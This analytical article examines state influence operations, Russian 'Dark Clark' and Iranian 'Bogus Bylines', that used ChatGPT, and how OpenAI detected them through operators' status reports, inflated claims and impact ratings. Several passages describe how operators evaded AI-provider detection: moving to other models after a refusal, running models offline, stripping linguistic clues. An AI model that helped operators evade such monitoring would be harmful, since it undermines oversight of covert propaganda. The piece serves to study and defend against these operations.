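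This match is good evidence that an outlet with few staff can detect such an operation from its own inbox, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT can recognise AI-written text. This is because the staff already suspected the two authors when they ran the review, and Anzalone does not report how often ChatGPT flagged genuine writers. The telephone calls, the misdirected email and the metadata were evidence about who had sent the articles, and would have been informative even if a human had written them.

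Cluster B was new to OpenAI. Nimmo told Antiwar.com that it "looked like a different operation, trying a similar kind of approach". Neither he nor Anzalone said who was behind it, though Nimmo called Iranian influence operations "a tangled web".

The review also found articles by authors in the two clusters in about half a dozen other outlets, some from as early as 2021. Anzalone does not say which authors had these early bylines. If either of the two Cluster A authors did, that persona would be about four years older than the first article OpenAI found and would predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they all belonged to Cluster B, OpenAI's timeline is unaffected. The early bylines might also belong to real people whom the review flagged by mistake.

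### Which checks could have worked

The outlets could most easily have exposed the personas by asking to talk to them. Antiwar.com now uses ChatGPT to check each submission's metadata, style and author biography, then either rejects flagged articles or requires a phone or video call. Its staff use the call to confirm that the author exists and wrote the article, and an impostor would find it difficult to fake authorship if the questions were detailed enough. However, an operation could hire a fluent English speaker to take the calls. Some genuine writers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as relatives in a country whose government they criticise, but an editor can still publish them under a pseudonym after learning privately who they are.

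A writer's earlier articles were poor evidence that the writer was real, because the operators had produced those too. Even CounterPunch, which the Alice Donovan persona had once deceived, published a Gonzalez article. An editor could have asked one of the earlier outlets whether anyone there had ever spoken to the author, although in this case staff at all of them may never have done so.

An editor who relies on an intermediary also needs to know what that intermediary checks. Adlerstein trusted PeaceVoice because it had sent him real columns for years. He could judge its taste and reliability from them, but they gave him little evidence of how it would handle an impostor. An open platform such as Daily Kos's community section has no editor to ask these questions. It can at least label posts as not vetted by staff, though the label may not appear when someone shares the article elsewhere.

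Larger publications have had similar problems, so it would be unfair to blame all this on carelessness at small ones. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", an apparently fictitious freelancer whose work seems to have been AI-generated. Checking is also harder for small outlets. Antiwar.com depends on small donations and keeps its staff to a minimum, and Anzalone describes the extra reviews as a burden.

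Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, has a strict policy against AI-generated content. Its editor-in-chief, Kelley Vlahos, told Antiwar.com that AI-generated pitches and stories had started flooding its inbox the year before. She defended the policy on grounds of integrity and quality, saying AI tools make writing "bloodless". There is no evidence that the magazine received anything from the Iranian operators. But an editor who gets many machine-written pitches from people who merely want a byline might not notice one from a covert operation.

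### What NPR found about the hoax in Peru

NPR also added to OpenAI's account of Dark Clark by finding a report in Extra, a Peruvian outlet, that a school had held an event about Ukraine of the kind the operators described. This gives some independent support to the operators' claim that at least one school complied, although NPR does not say whether Extra traced the event to the fake email.

NPR also says that, after a Polish news report about the school event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. NPR does not name the politician.

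The Polish report that NPR links to appeared on July 2, 2026 on the website of Myśl Polska, a nationalist weekly sympathetic to Russia. If the story reached Poland mainly through this weekly, the operators did not have to persuade a sceptical newsroom. The date also supports the view that the hoax did not prompt Law and Justice members to request a debate on the UPA, since they did so at the end of June. But other Polish articles about the school may have appeared earlier.

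## What the operators' status reports revealed

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. One report described a school event in Peru, and NPR knew to look for the event only because of that description. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that the operators wanted a shortcut, like many people who use AI at work, but "in this case it helped get them caught."

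According to Antoniuk, the Iranian operators also drafted internal reports, but they used ChatGPT mainly for articles, pitches and comments. Accordingly, OpenAI's account lists internal reporting after the planted articles and comments for Bogus Bylines, but first among Dark Clark's activities.

### What the reports contained

The Russian reports covered both tasks and results, much as a public relations agency might in a report to its client at the end of a campaign. According to NPR, the operators told their superior that they ran a research group and had recruited people who interviewed experts and wrote papers for it. They also listed reactions to their work, including news coverage and a politician's response. Lautman says the reports included the photographs from schools and the claims about Argentina's president as well.

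Neither Lautman nor NPR mentions whether the operators supplied links to the coverage or shared plans for future work. With links, OpenAI could have found the articles faster. Plans would have been even better evidence, because an operator who describes a story before it appears cannot have copied the idea from a newspaper.

Less is known about the Iranian reports, which included figures on the operation's performance. Anyone paying for the articles could have counted them, since they were all online under seven known names. Readership figures would have been easier to inflate, because few outlets publish them for individual articles.

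### Work done without ChatGPT

An operator who asks ChatGPT to write up a month's work may reveal everything the team did that month, including jobs that needed no AI, while a request for a forged letter reveals only the letter. Dark Clark's operators said they had paid researchers' salaries and put graffiti on walls in Buenos Aires. OpenAI would have had little chance of learning about either from requests for campaign material.

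The status reports mattered much more to the Russian case than to the Iranian one. OpenAI could search the web for articles that the Iranian operators had polished in ChatGPT, and the shared bylines led to others. Dark Clark had no common byline, and nothing visible connected a research website about the Indian diaspora, a recording about water in La Paz and a school event in Lima. The status reports gave investigators a reason to examine at least some of these together. According to NPR, the result shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

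OpenAI had learned about activity outside ChatGPT from users' paperwork before. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for tools that monitored social media. The tools ran on other companies' models, so OpenAI could not have watched them at work, but it learned from the pitches what the tools were supposed to do.

### How to check a claim

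OpenAI looked for evidence of the campaigns the operators mentioned. The hoax in Peru's schools shows why an investigator has to assess each claim in a status report separately, since some have much better support than others.

| What the operators claimed | Public trace | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| They emailed schools while posing as education officials | A warning from Peru's education ministry, reported only by BlackSeaNews | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
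| Some schools held the events | An article in the Peruvian outlet Extra about one school | Confirmed for one school |
| Schools sent back photographs | None reported | Unconfirmed |
| The story appeared in Peruvian and Polish media | Matching articles in both countries | Confirmed |
| A Polish member of the European Parliament reacted | A comment in the Polish press | Confirmed |

The best-supported claims concern public events. People exchange emails and photographs privately, and a head teacher who has been tricked has little reason to publish them. The weak support for the first claim is a problem because the case that the operators were responsible for everything else depends on it.

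OpenAI can see when an operator typed a claim, and that date could help establish responsibility, as with the oath in Ecuador. The operator's notes may also be more informative than the finished report, because language models often make a text sound more confident when asked to improve it. An operator might type that one school had replied and get back a paragraph about the enthusiastic response of local schools. OpenAI could compare the two versions, while the operator's superior would have seen only the finished report.

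To show that a claim is false, an investigator needs positive evidence, such as proof that someone else was responsible or a chat history in which the operators first learn of an event and then claim credit for it. A failed search is not enough, because city workers paint over graffiti and a small newspaper may not keep its articles online.

### Evidence that the operators exaggerated

OpenAI found that the Russian operators had overstated some of their successes and claimed credit for events they had not caused. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI concluded their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". OpenAI had evidently identified particular claims it believed were false, so its finding is firmer than a general warning that propagandists boast.

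NPR and Lautman do not name those events or explain how OpenAI ruled out the operators' involvement, so readers cannot judge the evidence. If BlackSeaNews is right that the operators asked ChatGPT for real incidents to take credit for, OpenAI could have traced a false claim from the first question to the finished report without a witness in Latin America.

Borrowing real incidents would also have made the false claims hard for outsiders to detect. Looking for the event in the press is the best check on the Peruvian story, but it is nearly useless if an operator took the event from the press.

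### Why operators exaggerate

Lautman jokes that Russian propagandists have discovered that AI can help them impress their bosses. She offers no further evidence about their motives, though the incentive is clear. A superior in Russia can confirm that an article appeared in Lima, but would struggle to find out why an editor ran it. The operators are best placed to explain, and their pay or next contract may depend on their answer. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person works for another who cannot fully observe the work.

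A 2024 leak detailed the same problem at the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind Doppelganger, a campaign that imitated the websites of well-known European newspapers. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued from the company's internal documents that it had misled its Kremlin sponsors about how well it was doing. It even cited Western exposure of its work as evidence of success. Politology's staff similarly celebrated a British diplomat's denial of their forged letter.

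Dark Clark's operators could also use OpenAI's October announcement to impress their superior. They lost their accounts, but they can now say that an American company gave them its highest rating to date. OpenAI can't easily avoid this if it wants to warn the public. It helps that OpenAI also reported in the announcement that the operators took credit for other people's work, which may prompt a superior who reads it to recheck their earlier reports.

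Dark Clark's superior may not have been deceived. Officials who have to justify a budget can also benefit from a flattering report, and may prefer not to ask how the operators know they caused a news story. There is no evidence of what the superior believed.

### What follows for reach and responsibility

An estimate of Dark Clark's reach should count only what people other than the operators observed. The Polish politician's reaction counts because it appeared in print. The estimate should include only one school that complied, unless someone finds another.

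The reports are also not enough to work out how often the operators succeeded, because the operators had little reason to list the journalists who ignored them or the forgeries that nobody shared. Even if every claim in a report were true, omitting these failures would make the operation look more effective than it was.

Operators expect to be rewarded for the results they claim responsibility for in status reports, which gives them a reason to invent successes. Their claims can still be true, and are more convincing when they include dull or embarrassing details than when they announce a triumph. An account of hiring a researcher does less for an operator's reputation than a scandal about the president of Argentina, so there was less reason to make it up. This is one reason to trust what the operators wrote about the Social Research Center more than what they wrote about Milei.

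The reports are worth taking seriously even though some of their claims were false. OpenAI found the articles about the Peruvian school event, and an employee who pads a list of achievements usually includes some real ones. Because some claims are padding, each one needs its own evidence.

### Sneer Review

OpenAI had seen similar internal documents in an operation it named Sneer Review. *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes accounts used to write social media posts in bulk, mainly from prompts in Chinese, and to draft internal performance reviews. KPBS (2025), a San Diego public radio station, quotes OpenAI as saying that one review described "in detail, the steps taken to establish and run the operation".

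The operators generated hostile comments about a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. They had manufactured some of the evidence for this claim. A superior who read about the backlash in a performance review would have found it as hard as an ordinary reader to tell how much of it was real.

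The operators had written both the review and the posts in ChatGPT, so OpenAI could compare them. It found that the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review. The review was therefore good evidence of how the operators worked, but weaker evidence of who employed them. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. This may well be true, but people sometimes invent a job or employer in a prompt to get a better answer.

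### The Chinese official in the February 2026 report

A closer precedent for Dark Clark is a case OpenAI described in February 2026, involving a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's investigators then found hashtags online that matched the plan.

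The refusal had not stopped the campaign, and OpenAI probably learned this only because the user asked for help with the write-up. OpenAI concluded that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

The user's reports also described an attempt to fake a Chinese dissident's death with an invented obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Rumours of the dissident's death did spread online in 2023. As in Peru, public evidence supported the claim that something had happened, and the explanation of who was behind it came from the report. Other claims were harder to check. The user described hundreds of workers with thousands of fake accounts, but an outsider who finds a few dozen of the accounts cannot tell whether the total is accurate.

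OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) provides some indirect support for this user's account of whom the Chinese authorities wanted to silence. The user had been involved in harassing the dissident Li Ying, and a different group of operators later tried to use ChatGPT to insult Li. Like the user, that group had ChatGPT write and polish its work reports, which revealed some of its precautions against detection.

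### If operators moved the paperwork to their own models

Status reports would be among the easiest tasks to move off ChatGPT. A modest open-weight model can summarise a list of tasks, and a superior will probably forgive an awkward sentence in Russian, though an editor may reject a pitch in clumsy English. An operation could therefore keep using ChatGPT for its English or Spanish and do its internal writing on its own computers. Politology's managers had already decided by May 2026 to run models on the organisation's own hardware.

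Without the status reports, OpenAI would still catch some of these operators through their forgeries or comments, but it would see only fragments of what they did. In Dark Clark's case, it might have found the scripts for fake recordings but never learned that the same people claimed to employ researchers. Reporters would have had no reason to connect an article in Extra with a Russian operation. OpenAI would also miss the operators' exaggerations, which are a useful sign of how poorly informed the people who order these operations may be.

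Publicity about status reports gives operators a reason to make this change, but so far many do not seem to have made it. OpenAI had described the habit in June 2025 and again in February 2026, yet Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to report on events from May 2026. If the reaction they reported was to the Polish article of July 2, they were still doing so that summer. They may not have read OpenAI's earlier reports, or they may have thought that a VPN protected them, though it does not hide what a user types into ChatGPT from OpenAI.

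OpenAI can learn only from careless operators, so its published cases probably overstate how many operators do their paperwork in ChatGPT. A more disciplined group might already do all of it offline, leaving investigators to depend on other sources, such as the leaks that exposed Politology and the Social Design Agency. Leaked files can show a budget or a chain of command, which Dark Clark's ChatGPT history did not, but they become public only when an insider or a hacker releases them. The first Politology leak became public more than a year after the date of its latest document, while OpenAI described Dark Clark's school hoax less than five months after the emails.

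## What ChatGPT contributed and how far the operations reached

Dark Clark received a higher rating than Bogus Bylines, although its operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, while the operators of Bogus Bylines used it on the articles and comments they published.

| | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to ChatGPT | Mainly status reports; also translation, editing, forged documents and scripts for recordings | Polishing articles, fitting them to submission guidelines, pitch emails, a biography, comments, status reports |
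| Tasks people apparently did | Research and interviews; hiring and paying staff; emailing schools | Supplying drafts, choosing outlets, dealing with editors |
| Route to an audience | Peruvian and Polish press, social media, the Social Research Center's website | Small and medium-sized outlets and their social media pages; comments on social media |
| OpenAI's rating | Category Five | Category Four for articles, Category Two for comments |

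Some of the work in the second row may have involved another company's AI, most likely the Iranian drafts.

All the operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, already combined AI-generated content with human work. Nimmo described them as "mixing the two", according to Michigan Public. The Israeli operation in that report also used AI to invent people and write their biographies, as the Iranian operators later did for Michael Harrison.

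### Peace Data and Alice Donovan

According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. Two older Russian cases support the comparison.

OpenAI likened the Social Research Center to a Russian operation from 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet, NPR reports. That operation was Peace Data, a website run by people connected to the Internet Research Agency. They used invented editors to recruit real freelance journalists, who were paid by the article and did not know whom they were working for. Facebook removed the site's 13 accounts and two pages in September 2020, after a tip from the FBI. Nimmo, then at Graphika, helped investigate the operation.

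Mia Clark's role at the center closely matches that of Peace Data's editors. In both cases an invented boss gave real people assignments, and their work made the organisation look genuine. However, the Peace Data editors' profile pictures showed AI-generated faces, so "pre-AI" is accurate only for the text.

OpenAI compared the seven Iranian personas to Alice Donovan, a fake freelancer whose operators wrote to CounterPunch in 2016. A US indictment in 2018 identified her as an invention of Russian military intelligence.

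Neither method of deception therefore depended on ChatGPT, but both older operations had to get publishable English without it. Peace Data paid writers, which added to its costs and gave more people a chance to notice something odd. Whoever wrote as Donovan plagiarised some of the text. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to produce fluent prose without paying writers or plagiarising.

### Whether the Iranian operators needed ChatGPT

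Linvill told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators because it gave them language that "looked and felt and read authentic", so much so that legitimate outlets published it. He said an Iranian operation like this one would have struggled much more a few years ago.

The available evidence about the editors supports him. Antiwar.com has standards for grammar and quality, and its staff became suspicious because of an email address and file metadata, not bad English. A clumsy draft might have been rejected at the outset.

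But Iranian operators had reached American newspapers before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, described a network of invented people that it thought served Iranian political interests. Some of them had published letters and guest columns in American and Israeli outlets. This earlier success shows that language was not an absolute barrier, but it doesn't refute Linvill, because a letter to the editor is much easier to write than a long article on the politics of the Gulf.

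OpenAI and Linvill could both be right, because OpenAI mainly compares how the operations were organised, while Linvill compares what Iranian operators could write. They disagree only if "easier" means that the operators saved time on articles they would have placed anyway.

The unpolished drafts would be the best evidence on this point. A researcher could give editors either the original or ChatGPT's revision, without saying which, and ask whether they would publish it. If editors accepted the originals almost as often, ChatGPT was a convenience. If they rejected most of the originals, Linvill would be right about its importance. A complete list of pitches, including those sent before the operators started using ChatGPT, would also help.

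### The question of scale

AFP's report, which The Straits Times carried, presents the case as an example of how easily state actors can use AI to spread sophisticated propaganda "on a mass scale".

The number of articles does not support this. Almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026 is about six a month, which one full-time columnist could write unaided. Peace Data published several hundred in 2020 without a chatbot, though it owned its website and had no outside editors to persuade. The Social Research Center's roughly 60 articles are also few for an organisation with paid staff.

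AFP's description fits the Iranian comments better. The operators generated them in batches, work that the Internet Research Agency had employed hundreds of people to do. But the comments were not very sophisticated, and almost nobody responded to them.

The danger AFP describes may still be real, since the operators could have used ChatGPT to prepare many more pitches than they did. But they would also have needed more editors willing to take articles from strangers, which ChatGPT could not supply. To assess ChatGPT's effect on the scale of Bogus Bylines, an investigator would need to know how many people worked on it and for how many hours. Six articles a month would be much more impressive from one part-time employee than from a team of ten.

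### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI exposed another Russian false front, the International Burke Institute, six weeks before Dark Clark, and ChatGPT had a supporting role there too. The institute published research and a "sovereignty index" that was favourable to Russia. OpenAI found that operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website, and that its models had not generated the articles on the site. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled that were linked to the institute's supposed experts, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

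The institute also used the names of real scholars. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that it listed experts who had died before it was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told him that she had no association with it. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank and said that other people's use of its material did not prove coordination. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

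The case offers some support for Linvill, because text written with ChatGPT can be compared with text written without it. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One article on the website, written without ChatGPT, called Germany's former three-party governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. A fluent writer would have written "traffic-light coalition". OpenAI took this as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language.

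Most of the posts received few views despite their better English. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which covers activity on several platforms with some signs that it reached real users. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official who wrote about the case for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations. Her view is close to OpenAI's, but she relied largely on its findings.

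The Burke Institute and the Social Research Center both needed a body of research that looked respectable, and neither seems to have got most of it from ChatGPT. Copying was cheap, but anyone with a search engine could detect it. Paying researchers cost more but produced articles that would pass such a search. This may be one reason OpenAI called the center the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

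### What Anthropic found in September 2026

Anthropic's investigation of several Iran-related operations gives more reason to think AI can change what operators are able to do, especially Mina's account of an operator who used Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist.

A human could have impersonated the activist, but would have had to read thousands of his Telegram posts and stay in character through every exchange. A model can process the posts quickly and keep up several conversations at once. Imitating a real person also means convincing people who know how he writes, whereas invented Iranian personas such as Hoskins only needed plausible biographies.

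Mina also describes state-aligned organisations that disguised the source of political material, which resembles Bogus Bylines. Operators linked to the security services used Claude to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. This is closer to surveillance than to persuasion, and it could do serious harm without reaching an audience.

OpenAI's remark about the pre-AI age concerned only Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Anthropic's findings therefore don't contradict it, but they are a reason not to apply it to influence operations in general. Mina does not say how many people the impersonator deceived or what came of the conversations, so the technique's practical importance is unclear.

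### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI is judging the importance of a tool it sells, and it bears less responsibility if propagandists would have managed almost as well without ChatGPT. It has taken a similar position since its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, when it said its services had not significantly increased the operators' audience. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reported that the company had not yet seen novel attacks enabled by its tools.

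OpenAI also has a motive to make the operations look important, since a serious case reflects well on the investigators who caught it. The October report could serve both of these conflicting motives, because it gives the operations high ratings but describes AI's contribution as modest. The motives don't make that description wrong, and the public histories of Peace Data and Alice Donovan support it.

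Outsiders cannot check the parts of OpenAI's account that depend on chat histories. According to NPR, OpenAI found that generating fakes was a minority of what the Russian operators did with AI, but only OpenAI can count the requests. Readers also cannot tell from the published Iranian articles how much ChatGPT changed them. An expert told Dark Reading in 2024 that no reliable detector of generated content existed, and Antiwar.com's staff encountered false alarms in 2026.

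OpenAI could let independent researchers examine some of the evidence, much as Facebook shared information about Peace Data's accounts with Graphika in 2020 before removing the accounts. The Iranian drafts would be a good choice because the finished versions are already public and OpenAI could remove the names of editors and other third parties.

### Why Dark Clark received Category Five

According to NPR, OpenAI considered Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation it had come across because the Polish member of the European Parliament responded in public. After a report about the school event in Peru, the member suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. The press coverage alone would have put the operation in Category Four on the Breakout Scale, and amplification by a high-profile person moved it to Five.

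Dark Clark's rating therefore seems to depend heavily on one politician's reaction to one hoax. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the Iranian articles and comments separately but gave Dark Clark a single rating. If it had rated the Russian activities separately, the Social Research Center's articles might have received a much lower rating, since no report describes a politician or newspaper repeating them.

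CyberScoop attributes both operations' high ratings to the fact-checks and official denials they provoked. This explanation is less convincing, because a fact-checker who debunks a video is not amplifying it in the way the scale requires. CyberScoop also gives no example of a fact-check or denial in response to the Iranian articles, which still reached Category Four.

Category Six, which covers policy responses and other concrete action, could also apply. At least one Peruvian school held an event, and Ecuador's education ministry filed a formal complaint about the loyalty oath. OpenAI may not have counted the event because the school was apparently following a forged instruction rather than reacting to a story that had spread. The complaint would count only if Dark Clark was behind the oath. The Polish politician's suggestion would have been a stronger reason for Category Six if a government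 had adopted it.

### The two Iranian ratings

The Iranian articles qualified for Category Four by getting beyond social media, but the scale refers to "mainstream media," and few of the outlets fit that description. Antiwar.com and CounterPunch are political sites with specific audiences, and Daily Kos's community section works much like a social media platform. The rating is generous but defensible, because the Port St. Joe Star is an ordinary local newspaper.

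Category Four shows that the operators got their work past editors or through an intermediary, but it isn't evidence of a large or enthusiastic readership. CyberScoop notes that the articles often drew few comments or social media reactions.

The comments ranked two categories lower because few people responded to them. They probably ranked above Category One because they addressed both English and Persian speakers.

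### Changed beliefs and private contacts

No category on the scale requires evidence that anyone changed their mind. For example, NPR describes the Polish politician as far-right, and hostility to Bandera was already common on the Polish right, so the story from Peru may have only prompted the politician to voice an opinion they already held.

Researchers could test the Iranian articles more directly by showing some readers Hoskins's column with his invented biography and others the same column with its Iranian origin disclosed. They could then compare both groups' views on the war with those of people who read neither version. This would measure the effect of one column on one day, but measuring the whole campaign would be harder because its readers were also following the war in the news.

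The effects of private contacts are also hard to assess. In an earlier case involving a supposed news outlet called Focus Lens News, OpenAI placed the public part of the operation at the low end of Category Two, but had too little evidence to assess its "social engineering and other covert activity". Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access. The Social Research Center's interviews with experts pose the same problem. If the operators used the interviews to gather information or make contacts, newspaper articles would not show the benefit.

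### Whether real media reach further than fake accounts

OpenAI claims that operations reach further when they place material in real media. If so, editors' checks may matter more than the removal of fake accounts. Bogus Bylines is the best evidence for this claim, because the same operators promoted similar views during the same war through both articles in real media and comments from fake accounts, and the articles reached further. Comparisons between different operations are less reliable, since a group that can cultivate editors may also have more money and skill.

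The Breakout Scale's criteria favour this conclusion, however. An article in an established outlet can reach Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a fake account's post with a million views can stay in Category Three. NPR describes the finding as a wider audience, which would be a stronger claim than a higher rating, but gives no readership figures for the placed stories.

Facebook follower counts are a poor measure of an outlet's readership, and follower counts can also mislead for fake accounts. Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X, but OpenAI warned that its account was probably an older one that someone had hijacked and repurposed.

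Some fake accounts do find an audience. OpenAI reports that the Telegram channels in the Burke Institute case generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Gulf County, where the Port St. Joe Star published Hoskins's column, has about 15,000 residents. If most of those followers were real, one channel could have reached more people than the newspaper did, though they might have trusted it less than they would a local weekly.

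The claim also compares operations that succeeded in placing material with operations that relied on fake accounts, whether or not those succeeded. It would leave out operators who pitched to editors without success, and OpenAI would have to include them to judge which route works better. Merely appearing to be associated with the media may also not be enough to reach many people. OpenAI found that a Russian operation had displayed its own brand, Newstop Africa, beside those of legitimate outlets, probably to borrow their credibility, but its audiences in 2025 were small.

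OpenAI is probably right that an unknown writer has a better chance of being read in an established outlet than on a new social media account. The outlets could help measure how much better. Middle East Monitor's page-view records, for example, would show how many times people opened the Iranian articles it ran.
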